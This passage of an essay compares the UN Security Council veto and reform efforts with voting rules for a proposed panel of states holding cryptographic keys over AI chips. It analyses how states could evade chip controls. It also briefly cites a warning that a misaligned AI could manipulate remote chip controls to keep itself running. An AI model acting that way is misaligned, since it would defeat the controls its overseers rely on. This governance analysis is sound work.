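The session on Palestine opened in 1997, and members can resume it without waiting for another veto. The Assembly used it to request the court opinion on the wall. In May 2024, after the United States had vetoed full UN membership for Palestine, the Assembly used the session to give Palestine more rights to take part in the Assembly's work. In December 2024 it demanded an immediate and permanent ceasefire in Gaza. The following September it voted 142 to 10, with 12 abstentions, to endorse a declaration setting out conditions for a Palestinian state.

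None of this ended the war or the occupation. The Assembly can record damage, collect evidence, request a legal opinion or send peacekeepers where the host government consents. It can also make it politically easier for willing states to act. It can do much less when only the government that cast the veto, or its ally, can change what happens.

### Kosovo, Iraq and North Korea

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 without the Council's authorisation. Two days later Russia proposed a resolution demanding a halt, which failed by 12 votes to 3. In June, after Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo, the Council authorised an international force there. Russia voted for the force, although it had opposed the campaign that made it possible.

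In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain dropped a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for the invasion of Iraq, because France had said it would veto it. They may not have had the nine votes they needed anyway. They then claimed that earlier resolutions already authorised force, but many governments and lawyers rejected this. That May the Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with the duties of that status, but it did not endorse the invasion.

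The Assembly for Peace Handbook lists both wars as cases in which states could have used Uniting for Peace but didn't. The governments that wanted to fight had good reason to avoid it, because they already had the aircraft and soldiers they needed, and a failed attempt to win two-thirds of the Assembly would have made their legal position look worse.

Acting without the Council's approval also caused problems later. In an introduction to a book on the Council, von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte write that the quarrel over Kosovo left "lasting scars in Moscow". When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he cited both the bombing of Belgrade and the war in Iraq. He would probably have invaded without those precedents, but they made it easier for him to accuse Western governments of hypocrisy.

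In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. That October eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to investigate violations themselves. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto the team's work, but the team has no UN mandate, so governments that distrust its members can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel that reported to the Council.

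### Voeten's outside options

A state's ability to act without the Council can affect a vote even if the state never uses it. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) used game theory to examine a superpower bargaining with other states that hold vetoes. He found that being able to act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, helps the superpower get agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though it usually still has to accept less than it wants.

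Suppose, for example, that a policy can range from 0 (no action) to 100 (a full-scale intervention). A superpower wants 100 and a rival veto holder wants 20, and each dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from what it wants. If the superpower can't act alone, the rival will veto anything above 40, because doing nothing is closer to the 20 it wants.

If the superpower can reach 80 by itself, but with drawbacks equal to losing 30 points, acting alone is as good for it as an agreement at 50. It would therefore rather act alone than accept 40. A rival that understands this will accept a compromise between 50 and 80. The rival can still veto the compromise, but the superpower would then act alone and reach 80.

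The rival may misjudge the threat. Voeten shows that uncertainty about the outside option can lead to unilateral action that every party would have preferred to avoid. In the example, if the rival thinks acting alone would take 50 points off the superpower's payoff, it will treat the threat as a bluff and refuse to go above 40. The superpower then acts alone, although both would have been better off agreeing on 60.

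The diplomacy before the Iraq war fits this pattern fairly well. In November 2002, while the United States was openly preparing to invade, all fifteen Council members voted to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Some of them might have blocked such a demanding text if they had thought there would be no war without it. But they would not authorise an invasion, and the United States invaded anyway.

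All five permanent members have the same veto and the same score on the Shapley-Shubik index of voting power. The index does not account for what a government can do after losing a vote. A state that can fight a distant war alone gets more from its seat than one that can only vote no, and a similar difference could develop between states that hold compute keys.

### Ways out of a key agreement

A key holder's outside option is the AI work it can do without the panel's signatures. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and several of its warnings also describe ways out of a key agreement. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty with a two-member council and favours strict limits, but his warnings are useful even to readers who don't share that aim.

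The easiest way to avoid the keys is to use chips that lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie note that almost all the world's computing power would lack it when controlled chips first appeared. Governments that expected controls could stockpile ordinary chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors count those in military data centres. Smuggled chips may leave no records. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track, but even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for one large secret training run.

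A state could also make its own chips, but this is much harder because no country has the whole supply chain for the most advanced ones. Barnett thinks tracking new production would be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He adds that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. The United States and China are better placed to try than a key holder that imports nearly everything.

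Falling compute needs would eventually let everyone get around a veto. Estimates cited by Barnett imply that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires no permission below 10²² operations. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below that threshold in about eight years at the slowest rate and a little over two at the fastest.

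The treaty's restrictions on research could slow this. The panel could also lower its threshold, but each reduction would bring smaller machines under its control, including many that people use for ordinary work.

A state could also get around start keys by running a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models fit into about one terabyte, which many home computers can store. A state that already has a capable model could therefore keep a copy and run it on a small group of unmonitored chips.

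A government's outside option would therefore be strong at first, while uncontrolled chips are plentiful, and weaken as those chips age. It could strengthen again as developers learn to get the same results with less compute. States with large existing stocks of chips, above all the United States, would have the advantage in the early years. A state without a key or a chip industry would gain mostly from the later improvements in efficiency.

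### No Assembly for a chip

States would have no equivalent of these routes for work done on controlled chips, because a cryptographic veto would stop them from using their own equipment, whereas a legal veto only withholds permission. If NATO's aircraft had needed signatures from all five permanent members to take off, Russia could have prevented the bombing of Yugoslavia simply by not signing. It could have blocked a rescue mission in the same way, however many governments supported it.

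The General Assembly's method wouldn't transfer easily either. After Suez, governments chose whether to follow the Assembly's recommendations, but a recommendation can't unlock a chip. If designers gave a larger group of states a second set of keys that could, the original key holders would no longer have a real veto. Without that power, the larger group could only criticize a reluctant key holder publicly, though this might still persuade it to sign.

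Governments that fear a reckless training run would welcome a lock that stops any coalition of states from starting one without every key holder's consent. But the lock would also let one hostile key holder block defensive work that a majority supported, such as running a model that finds and repairs software flaws.

A blocked state would then have a strong reason to leave the system altogether. NATO could bypass the Council in 1999 and still return to it that June because its members had never given up control of their aircraft. A government that breaks into its own chips or opens a secret data centre has violated the agreement itself, and other governments may respond by unlocking their own chips. Aarne and Petrie think a cheater could try to rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections, but the others would still wonder how many other sites it was hiding.

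Voeten's problem of uncertain threats would probably be worse with compute keys. Everyone could see NATO's air power in 1999, but a state that has found a flaw in the chips can't prove it without helping the others fix it, and a state with hidden chips can't reveal them without losing them. The other key holders would have to guess whether a threat to leave was real, and a wrong guess could restart the AI race.

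### How stable an agreement would be

The two-bloc model that Aarne and Petrie apply to cheating can also be used to measure the incentive to leave the agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Leaving is worth the value of winning the race, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and by the chance that the first to leave wins. The agreement is stable if this product is less than 1.

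They conclude that both sides could have enough reason to stay even if winning is worth 1.5, the first to leave has a 75% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is only 10%. But at those values leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 1.01, slightly more than the 1 from staying. Staying is better only if the first to leave has less than about a 74% chance of winning. The difference is tiny, but it means the chosen values leave no margin for stability.

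The next table applies the same formula to other values. The first side to leave benefits from leaving only if its chance of winning is higher than the percentage shown.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 20% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% | 48% |

The value of winning matters most. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A government that wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible might put it between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. In the bottom row every limit is below 50%, so a government that valued winning that highly would gain by leaving even if inspectors detected cheating at once and the race began on equal terms. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, this happens whenever winning is worth more than about 2.2.

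Aarne and Petrie put the chance of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race at 10%. They start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this figure because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the future in general, and because it could lead to a great-power war. That is reasonable, but the model depends on what governments believe the risk to be. If one of the two governments puts the risk at 2%, that government's limit falls to 68%, even if the true risk is much higher.

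The appendix also misstates how high the risk of catastrophe must be for cooperation to be stable whatever the first side's chance of winning. It sets the threshold at 1 divided by the value of winning, but the correct threshold is 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 1.5, a risk above 33% is enough, though the appendix's formula gives 67%. When winning is worth 3, the risk must exceed 67%, but the formula gives 33%, which would make a fragile agreement look safe.

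The result also depends on treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, and small changes in how a government values these outcomes can reverse it. If defeat by a rival is worth 0.3 and catastrophe remains at 0, leaving is worth 1.08 under the original assumptions, whereas lowering the value of catastrophe to −1 favours staying.

Even a stable agreement could collapse if one side fears that the other is about to leave. On the original assumptions, a side that stays while its rival leaves has an expected payoff of only about 0.34. If both leave at the same time with equal chances, each has an expected payoff of about 0.68. A government that thinks its rival is about to leave therefore does better by leaving too, even though both would prefer the agreement to last. Good monitoring can reduce that fear as well as catch cheating.

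The model is most useful for comparing agreements. In it, faster detection, a smaller prize for winning and a greater shared fear of catastrophe each make leaving an agreement less attractive, and this result is fairly robust. The model can't show that a particular agreement would last, and it leaves out third countries, which might catch up while the two blocs restrain each other.

It also connects with Voeten's argument about unequal power. Suppose one bloc is far enough ahead to have an 80% chance of winning a race. If the other original assumptions hold, staying outside an agreement is worth 1.08 to the leader and only 0.27 to the lagging bloc. An equal agreement is worth 1 to each, so the leader would refuse unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging bloc could offer concessions. If it gave up 0.1 and the leader gained as much,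 both would be better off inside the agreement. They would hold identical keys, but the leader might get a larger computing allowance or looser limits on the research it cared about most.

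## Attempts to restrain or reform the veto

A government that dislikes the veto can try to amend the UN Charter or persuade the permanent members to use the veto less. Amendment is very hard because Article 108 requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, currently 129 of 193, and then ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent ones. Any of the five can therefore block an amendment by refusing to ratify it.

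A permanent member can block a Charter amendment simply by never ratifying it, although its abstention or absence in the Council lets a resolution pass. Even a government that supports reform might fail to ratify an amendment, since an American president who wanted to limit the veto would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

The permanent members have sometimes ratified changes they didn't want. When the General Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained. All four had ratified the amendment by August 1965. But the amendment only added elected seats, so the permanent members lost far less by accepting it than they would by giving up the veto. Refusing it would also have offended dozens of newly independent states for little gain.

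### Promises not to use it

Most reformers have therefore asked the permanent members to promise restraint in using the veto. According to Security Council Report, the French foreign ministry's planning staff began working on veto restraint in late 1999, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's approval. In 2000, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, while the UN was still dealing with its failures to stop mass killing in Rwanda and at Srebrenica in Bosnia.

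The commission's report of December 2001 introduced the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. The commission asked the permanent members to agree not to veto military intervention for this purpose if a majority supported it, unless their "vital state interests" were at stake. In practice, each member would decide what its own vital interests were. Russia could have named its alliance with the Syrian government, and the United States its alliance with Israel. The agreement would therefore have restrained a permanent member mainly when it had little reason to use its veto anyway.

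At a UN summit in 2005, world leaders endorsed the responsibility to protect but left out any mention of restraint in using the veto, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected. In May 2012 five small states (Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland) brought the General Assembly a draft resolution asking permanent members to explain every veto in writing and not to veto action against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

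The Assembly could only have recommended this, but the permanent members still strongly opposed it. Some other governments feared it would distract from enlarging the Council. The UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, then advised that the draft needed approval from two-thirds of UN members, not a simple majority, and the five states withdrew it.

The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency group (ACT), which now has 27 member states, took up their aims. Under its 2015 Code of Conduct, states promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end atrocities. A UN official told Security Council Report that Britain had made the word "credible" a condition of its support. Without it, a government could describe a draft that favoured its own side in a war as an attempt to prevent genocide, and the signatories would have promised not to oppose it. But each signatory decides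 for itself which drafts are credible, so it can always justify a no vote by saying that the draft isn't credible.

In the same year, France and Mexico launched a declaration supporting a "collective and voluntary agreement" among the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities. France has suggested that the UN Secretary-General could identify such cases, on his own initiative or at the request of the UN's human rights chief or of fifty states from different regions. This would at least prevent a government that wants to cast a veto from deciding whether the case qualifies.

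The declaration has the support of 107 states, but France is the only permanent member among them, so the collective agreement has not been reached. The Code has 130 signatories, including France and Britain, neither of which has cast a veto since 1989. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither initiative. These three states cast all 91 vetoes since 1990 that the official records attribute to a member.

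The Code's other 128 signatories have no veto, but any of them could be elected to the Council, where their votes would count towards the nine a resolution needs. The promise covers only votes against a draft, though, and an elected member can deny a draft its ninth vote just as effectively by abstaining.

Some lawyers think a promise is unnecessary because international law already forbids vetoes that block action against atrocities. Jennifer Trahan bases this argument on the Genocide Convention, the Geneva Conventions, the purposes of the UN Charter and a few rules so basic that no treaty can override them. She has suggested that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, urged the Assembly to do so in September 2025. Sceptics reply that governments worded the 2005 summit text to avoid giving the Council a legal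 duty to stop atrocities. The sceptics are probably right about that text, but Trahan also relies on older treaties that it did not change.

### A debate after every veto

Under the veto initiative, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 April 2022, the Assembly automatically holds a debate within ten working days of any veto, whatever the subject, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. The initiative doesn't depend on promises from the permanent members.

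The resolution invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report at least 72 hours before the debate. The member that cast the veto may speak first, but it does not have to speak or explain its veto. Every vetoing member chose to speak in the debates held up to the end of 2025.

Liechtenstein led the initiative, and 83 states co-sponsored it, including Britain, France and the United States. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, and Security Council Report suggests that the three Western members saw a way to criticise Russia's veto indirectly. Britain and France risked little because they no longer cast vetoes. The United States could expect the Assembly to discuss its vetoes on Israel anyway, in the emergency session on Palestine.

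The debate can't overturn a veto, and it doesn't automatically lead to a resolution. According to allAfrica, it usually ends in a factual report to the Council, without recommendations. In September 2025 the Assembly asked its presidents to include recommendations for action in these summaries. Philémon Yang, then its president, had already called on members to consider how to make the debates' results more binding, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Debates Russian Federation’s Security Council Veto of European Amendments* (2025). Members can't make the results very binding, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters.

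The debate on Western Sahara in November 2026 was the sixteenth. Two weeks earlier, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, had spoken of 21 meetings, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026). But his predecessor had given the same number in April, before the debate on Iran.

The sixteen debates covered 17 of the 23 drafts and amendments that permanent members vetoed after the initiative began. The other six concerned Ukraine or Gaza, on which the Assembly had emergency sessions open. A United Nations University table marks the American veto on Gaza in June 2025 as one of these six. The exception therefore applies mostly to the wars people have in mind when they criticise the veto, though emergency sessions can pass resolutions as well as hold debates.

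Permanent members have mostly used their speaking time to defend themselves. According to the United Nations' *Russian Federation’s Recent Vetoing of Security Council Resolution on Sudanese Conflict*, Russia said in November 2024 that it would not cast a veto without "real justifications" and that only Sudan's leaders could ask for foreign troops there. Other states have sometimes used the occasion to act together. The ten elected Council members made their first joint statement to the Assembly in March 2024, after an American veto on Gaza. In April 2026 the six Arab sponsors of the Hormuz draft announced they would prepare another.

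### Whether restraint followed

The yearly figures show no lasting fall in vetoes.

| Year | Drafts and amendments vetoed | Vetoes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 | 7 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3 |
| 2019 | 3 | 6 |
| 2020 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 | 5 |
| 2023 | 6 | 7 |
| 2024 | 7 | 8 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to early December | 3 | 5 |

Permanent members cast 28 vetoes on 23 drafts and amendments in the four years and seven months after the initiative began, compared with 20 vetoes on 15 in the same length of time before it.

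India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, has used similar figures to argue that the initiative failed as a deterrent. He counted 18 vetoes between April 2022 and 2024, compared with four in the previous two years, according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*. The record has 19 up to the end of 2024 and seven in the two years before the initiative, so the rate still doubled, from 3.5 vetoes a year to about seven. A longer comparison shows a smaller increase, because those two years were unusually quiet, with a single veto in 2021.

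These counts can't show how many vetoes permanent members would have cast without the initiative. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza would probably have led to more vetoes under any procedure. The initiative may also have changed what governments bring to a vote. A sponsor whose draft is sure to be vetoed now has a reason to insist on a vote, because the veto will trigger a debate in front of all 193 members. A permanent member that wants to avoid the debate has a reason to threaten a veto early, since a pocket veto doesn't trigger one. The first effect would raise the count and the second would lower it, without either side becoming more willing to compromise. The figures make a strong deterrent effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a weak one.

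### Proposals to change who can block

Since 2009, governments have discussed structural reform of the Council in the General Assembly's Intergovernmental Negotiations. They disagree about whether fewer or more states should hold a veto.

In the Assembly's veto debates, Argentina, Mexico and New Zealand have called for the veto's abolition. In October 2026 Pakistan's delegate said that the veto should be "abolished or at least severely restricted" and that new members must not receive it. Pakistan belongs to Uniting for Consensus, a group that opposes new permanent seats and would instead create longer, renewable elected terms.

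India says that as long as the veto exists, every permanent member of a reformed Council should have it. African states want two permanent seats, and the Arab Group wants one with "all the prerogatives of full membership", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Expresses Dismay at Security Council Failure to Maintain Peace*. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan campaign together for permanent seats as the Group of Four. Brazil supports a compromise in which new permanent members would promise not to use their vetoes for 15 years, pending a review, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Confronts Security Council Veto*.

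The case for extending the veto rests on fairness and is strong, because it is hard to explain why Britain should have a veto and India should not. But every new holder makes blocking easier. If each permanent member independently accepts 95% of drafts, 77% of drafts avoid a veto with five holders, and 57% do with eleven (the present five, the Group of Four and two African states). The 15-year promise would postpone this problem, but the review might not solve it, since the new permanent members could refuse to ratify an amendment that took away their vetoes.

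Singapore supports new permanent seats without a veto, and in September 2024 the Biden administration backed two such seats for Africa. Pakistan has suggested adding elected members and changing the number of votes needed to pass a resolution, as a check on the veto. A larger elected membership could more easily block a draft that the permanent members want, but it still couldn't pass one that a permanent member opposes.

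Requiring two vetoes to block a draft would address that directly. Of the 23 drafts and amendments vetoed since the initiative began, only five drew two vetoes, all from China and Russia. If everyone had voted the same way under a two-veto rule, the eight American vetoes and the ten that Russia cast alone would not have blocked anything. The real effect would be smaller, because allies would have more reason to vote together. The United States would lose the most, since it cast all of its vetoes alone.

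Another approach is to limit the veto by subject, as Bernard Baruch proposed for atomic energy and the five small states proposed for atrocities. Someone would then have to decide whether a draft resolution falls within the exempt subject, and if that decision could be vetoed, the double veto would return.

Some permanent members have been reluctant to reform the veto, and others have openly defended it. Russia has told the Assembly that the veto is a right that should push the Council towards compromise. Commenting on the Russian veto on Western Sahara, France said that using the power requires "restraint and discernment", according to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026). Britain has advocated a Council of about 25 members with permanent places for the Group of Four and Africa, and China has warned against a club of big and rich nations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly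 Hears Renewed Appeals for Substantive Security Council Reform*. The British and Chinese statements are mostly about membership. Many states wanted the Assembly's resolution of September 2025 to mention the veto as an obstacle to stopping atrocities, but some permanent members had the reference removed.

In the Pact for the Future, a September 2024 declaration, governments promised to step up efforts to agree on the veto's future, including limits on its scope and use. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly postponed the negotiations to its next session after 17 rounds without a concrete result, according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*. India wants a written text and deadlines, but it also insists on settling the veto together with the Council's size, categories of membership and regional balance. That demand is reasonable for a country seeking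 a seat, but it means that a dispute about any of these questions can hold up all the others, long before a permanent member has to decide whether to ratify anything.

In April 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said members had taken "small steps" toward Security Council reform, according to INDIA New England News' *UNGA President Says “Small Steps” Made Toward UN Security Council Reform*. Her example was the debate on the Hormuz veto, but that debate had not resulted from the negotiations.

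### Reviving a rule already in the Charter

Governments have ignored the obligatory abstention for decades, but unlike these proposals, it is already in Article 27(3) and needs no ratification.

The Pact for the Future calls for full adherence to the article. At a Council debate on working methods in November 2025, nine speakers from outside the Council, some representing groups of states, asked members to obey the article, but no Council member made the same request.

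Security Council Report sets out several ways to revive the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting on Chapter VI decisions. The Council could adopt a statement defining a "dispute" and a "party", but the permanent members have little reason to agree to one. The Assembly could adopt its own definitions, although a vague compromise might give future offenders a better excuse than they have now. It could also ask the International Court of Justice, but it couldn't control the answer. All UN members could sign a joint promise to abstain in their own disputes. Sponsors could also write "Chapter VI" into their drafts so that nobody can claim the rule doesn't apply. This is the easiest option to try because sponsors don't need anyone's permission. It would make a breach more obvious but would not prevent a party to the dispute from voting.

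### Which restraints a chip could enforce

A key panel would also need a rule for changing its rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, an update to the chips' rules needs every approver's signature. If the voting rule is part of that software, any approver can block a change that would remove its veto, as a permanent member can under Article 108. If the voting rule is built permanently into the chips' circuits, even a unanimous panel could not change it without replacing the chips.

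Designers can't avoid this by making amendments easier than ordinary decisions. Suppose a training run needs all five signatures but a change to the voting rule needs only four. If one state refuses a run, the other four can lower the requirement to four signatures and then approve the run, so the fifth state never had a real veto. A long delay before any change takes effect would give that state time to bargain or leave, and chips could enforce the delay with the same clock that tracks when their rules expire.

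They could also give the veto an end date. The panel might require five signatures for its first ten years and four after that, unless all five holders agreed to keep unanimity. The Charter's veto, by contrast, lasts until every holder gives it up. The Group of Four's 15-year promise could work the same way, with chips programmed not to require a new holder's signature until a set date.

Other restraints on the Council's veto would be harder to turn into code.

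| Restraint | What chips could enforce | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals needed to block | Accept any four of five signatures | Nothing |
| End date for the veto | Lower the number of signatures on a set date | Nothing, unless the holders want an extension |
| No veto on certain subjects | Exempt small runs and models the panel has already approved | Whether a large new run is defensive or safety research |
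| Reasons for every refusal | Count a refusal only if it comes with a signed statement | Whether the reasons are honest |
| No refusal of "credible" requests | Nothing | Whether a request is credible |

Requiring key holders to give reasons for a refusal would need an extra mechanism, because a chip normally detects only that a signature is missing. The panel could post each request on a public log and give the holders, say, ten working days to post a signed refusal. If none arrived, the log would issue a certificate that chips accept in place of the missing signature. States without keys could then debate each refusal, as the General Assembly debates each veto. But whoever ran the log could falsely claim that no refusal had arrived, and would therefore become a very powerful key holder.

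Aarne and Petrie rely partly on promises. They want any international agreement based on this technology to deal only with genuine threats to international security, and suggest that states write protections against abuse into their laws or constitutions. "Genuine" is as open to argument as "credible" is in the Code of Conduct. But a national court might enforce those protections against its own government, whereas no court can enforce the Code. They also want to limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and keep it off personal devices, which manufacturers can do by leaving the mechanism out of those devices.

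### Rules about future rules

Software could also limit what later software may do. Aarne and Petrie discuss "rules about future rules", which would make a chip reject certain updates even if they carried enough signatures. If states knew that the panel could never pass abusive rules, they might accept a k-of-n rule without a veto.

The difficulty is defining abuse. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a principle that future rules must not favour or disadvantage particular states. A chip could reject an update that names a country, but it would accept a rule against a type of chip that only one country uses. A general checking program cannot solve the problem either, because the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property.

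A narrower check is possible if updates may only fill in numbers on a fixed form. The form could, for example, let the panel set the largest unlicensed training run anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and require every licence to last at least 30 days. A chip can check such limits easily. But the panel could do nothing about a danger that nobody foresaw when the form was written, such as a new method that makes small runs hazardous. If the holders could rewrite the form, someone would have to decide how many signatures that takes, which raises the problem of Article 108 again.

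The ratchet, which only lets rules become more permissive, is easier to build. Aarne and Petrie point out that it requires no check on the content of updates, because the chips would never force owners to install an update.

Without forced updates, nobody could make owners install a repair if the original software failed to block something it should have blocked. The panel also couldn't add new kinds of control, such as operating licences, to chips it had already sold. Because these problems are serious, Aarne and Petrie consider a ratchet mainly for a panel that starts with very strict rules. They imagine the restricted chips going first to data centres that run only approved models, while almost all other computing remained unrestricted. Research would move to the restricted chips later.

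A ratchet that only let rules loosen would also limit the veto to keeping strict rules in place, since there would be no new restrictions to block. This would suit a cautious state, but a state that wanted to build quickly would have to persuade every approver each time it wanted a rule loosened.

Designers could also apply a ratchet to the voting rule, letting the panel reduce the number of required signatures but never increase it. All five holders would have to agree to the first reduction. After that, no later government could restore its veto, and the panel could not raise the number again even if a majority began to abuse its power.

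### When practice can't change the rule

The Council's members have changed the veto considerably without amending the Charter. They decided that an abstention doesn't block a resolution, and they stopped applying the obligatory abstention.

Chips that enforced Article 27(3) as written would have prevented both changes. Russia could not have vetoed a Chapter VI resolution on its own war, provided that someone had identified it as a party to the dispute. But any permanent member could have blocked a resolution by abstaining, and the Council's work on many subjects would have stopped until all five ratified an amendment. Whether a fixed rule is better therefore depends on how good the rule is. Later members were right to stop treating abstentions as vetoes, but wrong to stop requiring parties to a dispute to abstain.

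A panel for AI would be more likely than the Council to get its rules wrong, because the technology changes much faster than diplomacy. It could let its rules adapt through practice by having chips enforce only a few firm limits and letting officials decide the rest. Those officials could treat an abstention as consent or expand a list of exempt runs without new software. They could also let a good rule lapse, as the Council did.

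States have the best chance of agreeing on limits before anyone receives a key. Aarne and Petrie note that governments might accept a rule that lets a large majority overrule any one of them if they are unsure enough who would be overruled. Once the keys exist, each holder will have a much better idea of what it would lose. The smaller states at San Francisco were already too late, since everyone there knew which five states would hold the veto.

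## Comparing designs for a panel of key-holding states

A key panel's voting rule largely determines what the panel can prevent, so this section applies several rules to the same events. The events are invented illustrations, not forecasts. They all assume that five states hold keys and that every AI chip concerned has working controls that nobody has found a way around.

### Four designs and three cases

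The four designs are:

- Unanimity to start. A chip needs a daily licence that all five states have signed.
- Unanimity to stop. A daily licence from any one of the five is enough, so a chip stops only if all five refuse.
- 4-of-5 with exclusion. A daily licence needs four signatures, and the panel ignores the signature of the state whose company is involved (the home state).
- Majority extension. Chips follow a common set of rules that lasts three months. New rules need four signatures, and any three states can extend the old ones.

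In one case, a laboratory in a key-holding state has a training run that the other four holders think is dangerous. In another, chip licenses are due for renewal while two of the five states are at war. Each enemy refuses to license the other's chips, while the three neutral states sign for everyone. In the third, four states have evidence that an AI system in worldwide use must be shut down everywhere, but the home state of the company that built it disagrees.

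| Design | Dangerous run | Renewal during a war | Shutdown everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to start | Blocked | Both enemies' chips stop | Works within a day |
| Unanimity to stop | Goes ahead | All chips keep running | Fails |
| 4-of-5 with exclusion | Blocked | Both enemies' chips stop | Works within a day |
| Majority extension | Blocked only if the current rules forbid it | All chips keep running under the old rules | Works within three months |

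Excluding the home state adds no protection against the dangerous run, because that state has only one of the four signatures it needs. Under unanimity to stop, the home state can license its own laboratory even if all the others object. Under majority extension, the result depends on whether anyone foresaw the danger. If the current rules allow the run, the laboratory can start without asking permission. The other four states can pass a stricter rule, but the laboratory can put off installing it until the old version expires, which may give it almost three months to finish.

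If two key-holding states go to war, a rule that every key holder must approve the running of AI chips gives each of them a weapon. Either can refuse to sign, which shuts down the AI used by the other side's hospitals as well as its army. This favors the country that relies less on AI. Chips in neutral countries also keep running only as long as both enemies keep signing.

Excluding a state's signature from licenses for its own chips does harm when that state is at war with another panel member. Under a plain 4-of-5 rule, the state could license its chips with the signatures of the three neutral members. If the panel excludes that state's signature but still requires four, the enemy must sign. The panel could exclude the enemy too, but only three signatures would remain, so it would also have to lower the requirement.

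Majority extension works best during the war, because the three neutrals can renew the rules for everyone. A state at war also has less reason to refuse renewal, since it can't withhold common rules from its enemy alone. But new rules would need a signature from at least one of the states at war, so a flaw that engineers found during the war might go unfixed until the war ended.

Under unanimity to start, the shutdown works quickly because one refusal is enough. That is useful if the evidence is sound, but a single government that misreads it could cause a damaging shutdown. Under unanimity to stop, the home state can go on licensing the system anywhere in the world. The other four could cut the power in their own data centres, but the system would survive elsewhere. A thief with a single stolen key could also keep it running. The thief might be the system itself, since Sastry and colleagues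 warn that a misaligned AI, one whose goals its developers did not intend, could manipulate remote controls on chips.

Under majority extension, the four can ban the system, but the home state can delay the ban until the old rules expire. If two states disputed the evidence, the other three couldn't pass a ban. They could only refuse to extend the old rules, which would lock every governed chip. If the panel had already made the system a permanently permitted use under Aarne and Petrie's baseline, no vote could stop it.

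No design would control copies of an AI system on uncontrolled chips. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by preventing dangerous systems from being trained, because controlling finished ones would take more invasive measures. Their draft treaty lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, but the United States or China could veto the pause. Either country could therefore block a run from starting and protect one that had already started.

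The results change if the run is harmless and only one rival objects, perhaps because it wants its own laboratories to catch up. Unanimity to start still blocks the run. So does exclusion, since all four other states have to sign. The other two designs let the run go ahead, though majority extension does so only if the current rules allow it.

A combination would handle these cases better than any of the four designs. Suppose chips followed common rules with majority extension but also needed a daily licence from any three states. The four worried states could then stop the dangerous run or the deployed system within a day. The neutrals could keep chips running during the war, and one rival couldn't block a harmless run. But any three states could shut down the chips of the other two. The United States and China would each probably reject this if the remaining holders were the other's allies.

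### Weighted votes at the IMF

States on a panel don't need equal votes. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial difficulty, gives its 191 members very different voting power. Under an amendment whose text the Parliament of Australia has published, all members share 5.502% of the votes equally, about 0.03% each. The rest depend on each member's quota, roughly its financial stake in the fund.

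The United States has the most votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts its share at 17.43%, but this appears to be its share of the quotas. The formula converts that quota share to 17.43% × 0.94498 + 0.03%, or 16.5% of the votes, which matches the figure in GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*.

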